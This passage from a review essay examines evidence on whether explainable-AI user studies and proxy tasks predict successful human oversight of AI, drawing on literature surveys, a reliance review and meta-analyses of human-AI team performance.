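Other searches have produced very different counts. Rong and colleagues analysed 97 papers with human evaluations from a five-year period, while *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included user tests. The counts differ partly because each team included different kinds of papers. The 18,254 papers include some that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which specialists can check directly, but Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority. They add that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. The true share is uncertain, but none of these counts suggests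 that human testing is the norm.

Studies that validate a proxy task must be rarer still, because they have to measure both the proxy and the oversight outcome. The count of 128 covers papers with any kind of human test, and many of the tests were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and a number relied on two or three experts. Many only asked people whether they found the explanation explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. These questions measure opinions, which predicted decisions poorly in both the meal experiments and the second fraud study.

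### What the human tests leave out

Pičulin and colleagues report that most user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. They also found that the participants and settings had little in common with those in real use.

Earlier examples show why these omissions matter. Without a baseline, Kares and colleagues couldn't show that either of their explanation methods helped. In the hotel review experiment, researchers could learn that random highlights produced most of the benefit only because they included them as a placebo. Realistic conditions don't guarantee consistent results either. The two fraud studies used the same analysts but had conflicting results.

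Few researchers seem to be working on these problems. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas describes a survey, carried out with a language model, of papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the papers proposed new explanation methods, and very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions.

Studies of reliance come closer to measuring oversight, because they record whether people accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 such studies, selected from 729 search results.

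| Feature of the study | Number of studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Used lay participants | 20 |
| Had people decide before seeing the AI's advice | 20 |
| Reported the accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Reported overreliance | 13 |
| Reported under-reliance | 8 |
| Used a simulated AI | 7 |

About a third of the studies used a simulated AI: the researchers imitated an AI system instead of building one. This let them control when the AI was wrong, but its mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. The meal experiments, which are the best-known evidence against proxy tasks, also used a simulated AI and so have the same weakness.

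Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer may also make them look like better overseers than they would be at work. In the apartment experiments, showing people the model's workings no longer did harm once they had made their own estimates. But people who approve a coding agent's changes have rarely written their own version first.

Ten of the 22 studies used measures that, like the one Casolin and colleagues describe, leave out mistakes that the person and the AI share. Such measures can greatly overstate the hit rate. Suppose an AI gets 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and a person independently gets 40 of the same questions wrong. If the person keeps the right answer on 45 of the other 60, they score 75%. But if they catch none of the shared mistakes, their hit rate is only 45%.

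The review recommends realistic evaluations over one-off experiments with online workers and proxy tasks. The recommendation is sensible, but it is based on Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework and adds no new evidence that proxy tasks fail.

### Average results for people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, into an average effect. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, an effect size in standard deviations that corrects for small samples.

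People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results varied widely between experiments, so the average does not reliably predict how any particular system will perform.

The results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose between fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.19), but the interval of −0.09 to 0.48 includes zero and only 34 of the results came from such tasks. Approving or rejecting an AI's output is a choice between fixed options, so the first result is more relevant to oversight.

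Results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own accuracy. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the theoretical result that spotting errors takes knowledge of the task.

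Oversight can be useful even when the human and AI together do worse than the AI alone. The careful checker in the booking example stops most of the bad bookings but would count as a failure if judged against the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to update it as new papers appear (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence.

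Using AI agents could introduce errors. GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers, and Claude Fable 5.1 checked a sample of 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers, whose own checks were also small, call for larger independent audits.

### What explanations add

In the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did not perform significantly better or worse in experiments with explanations than in experiments without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. But the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

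A better comparison gives some people the AI's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled such comparisons, with 7,706 participants in total. Adding explanations improved accuracy by g = 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would be about 1.4 percentage points if people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points.

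Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, and the studies with a higher risk found larger benefits.

| Risk of bias | Average gain from explanations (g) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The gain in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero. Feature attributions, examples and counterfactual explanations didn't differ significantly. The reliance review lists feature-based and example-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

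*AutoAnalysis* is more favourable to explanations. The gain from using generative AI, rather than working alone, was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer that came with it. The researchers also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as exploratory. Newer models may give more useful explanations, but showing this would require experiments that present the same answers with and without explanations.

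Haag's results may also explain why proxy tasks sometimes seem to predict little. After he removed five outliers, only about 15% of the variation between the remaining results reflected real differences rather than chance. If most explanations change accuracy by nearly the same small amount, even an excellent proxy has few real differences to predict. A large gain on a prediction task, such as the 20 points that Grad-CAM added for huskies and wolves, would then poorly predict the gain in decision accuracy.

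But accuracy scores can miss differences that matter for oversight, as they did in the meal experiments. Average scores can also rise without better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that people became better at telling correct from incorrect advice. To find out whether proxies predict oversight, a meta-analysis would need to pool hit rates and false alarm rates separately.

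A survey that tested whether proxy tasks predict successful oversight would also need results from the proxy tasks. Haag excluded 15 papers in which people had to predict the model's output, because they weren't comparable with studies of decisions. Those papers could be a starting point for comparing how much the same explanation method improves people's predictions and their decisions on similar data. The comparisons would be rough, since the participants and AI systems would differ, but they would cover more designs than any single experiment has.

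### The case for cheap tests

An untested proxy may still be a good one. In the breast cancer trials where relapse-free survival predicted overall survival well, it was just as good a surrogate before anyone tested it. The surveys show how little researchers know about their proxies, which is a reason to run more validation studies and to make weaker claims until those studies are done.

Suh and colleagues defend imperfect human tests by comparing them with the datasets used to measure AI accuracy. Researchers rely on those datasets even though they also contain human biases, take a long time to collect and may not match the intended use. Without a cheap human test, developers often rely on their own opinion that an explanation is clear. In the capture-the-flag experiments, people who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, which is a reason to distrust such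 opinions.

Speed is another argument for proxy tasks. Chen and Talwalkar found studies with real users important but slow, and their AIhub article calls for more efficient ways to evaluate explanations. Few teams could test every new design with fraud analysts or doctors, so they need a way to choose which ones to test.

A cheap prediction test helps a team choose which designs to test with professionals only if designs that work are more likely to pass it. Suppose 20 of 100 designs would improve oversight, and the test passes 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Then 48 designs pass, of which 16 work. By testing only those 48 with professionals, the team would find most of the good designs for about half the cost of testing all 100. If the test instead passed 40% of both groups, 40 designs would pass and only eight of them would work, which is no better than the team could expect from picking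 40 at random. The team would also discard 12 good designs, perhaps believing it had evidence against them.
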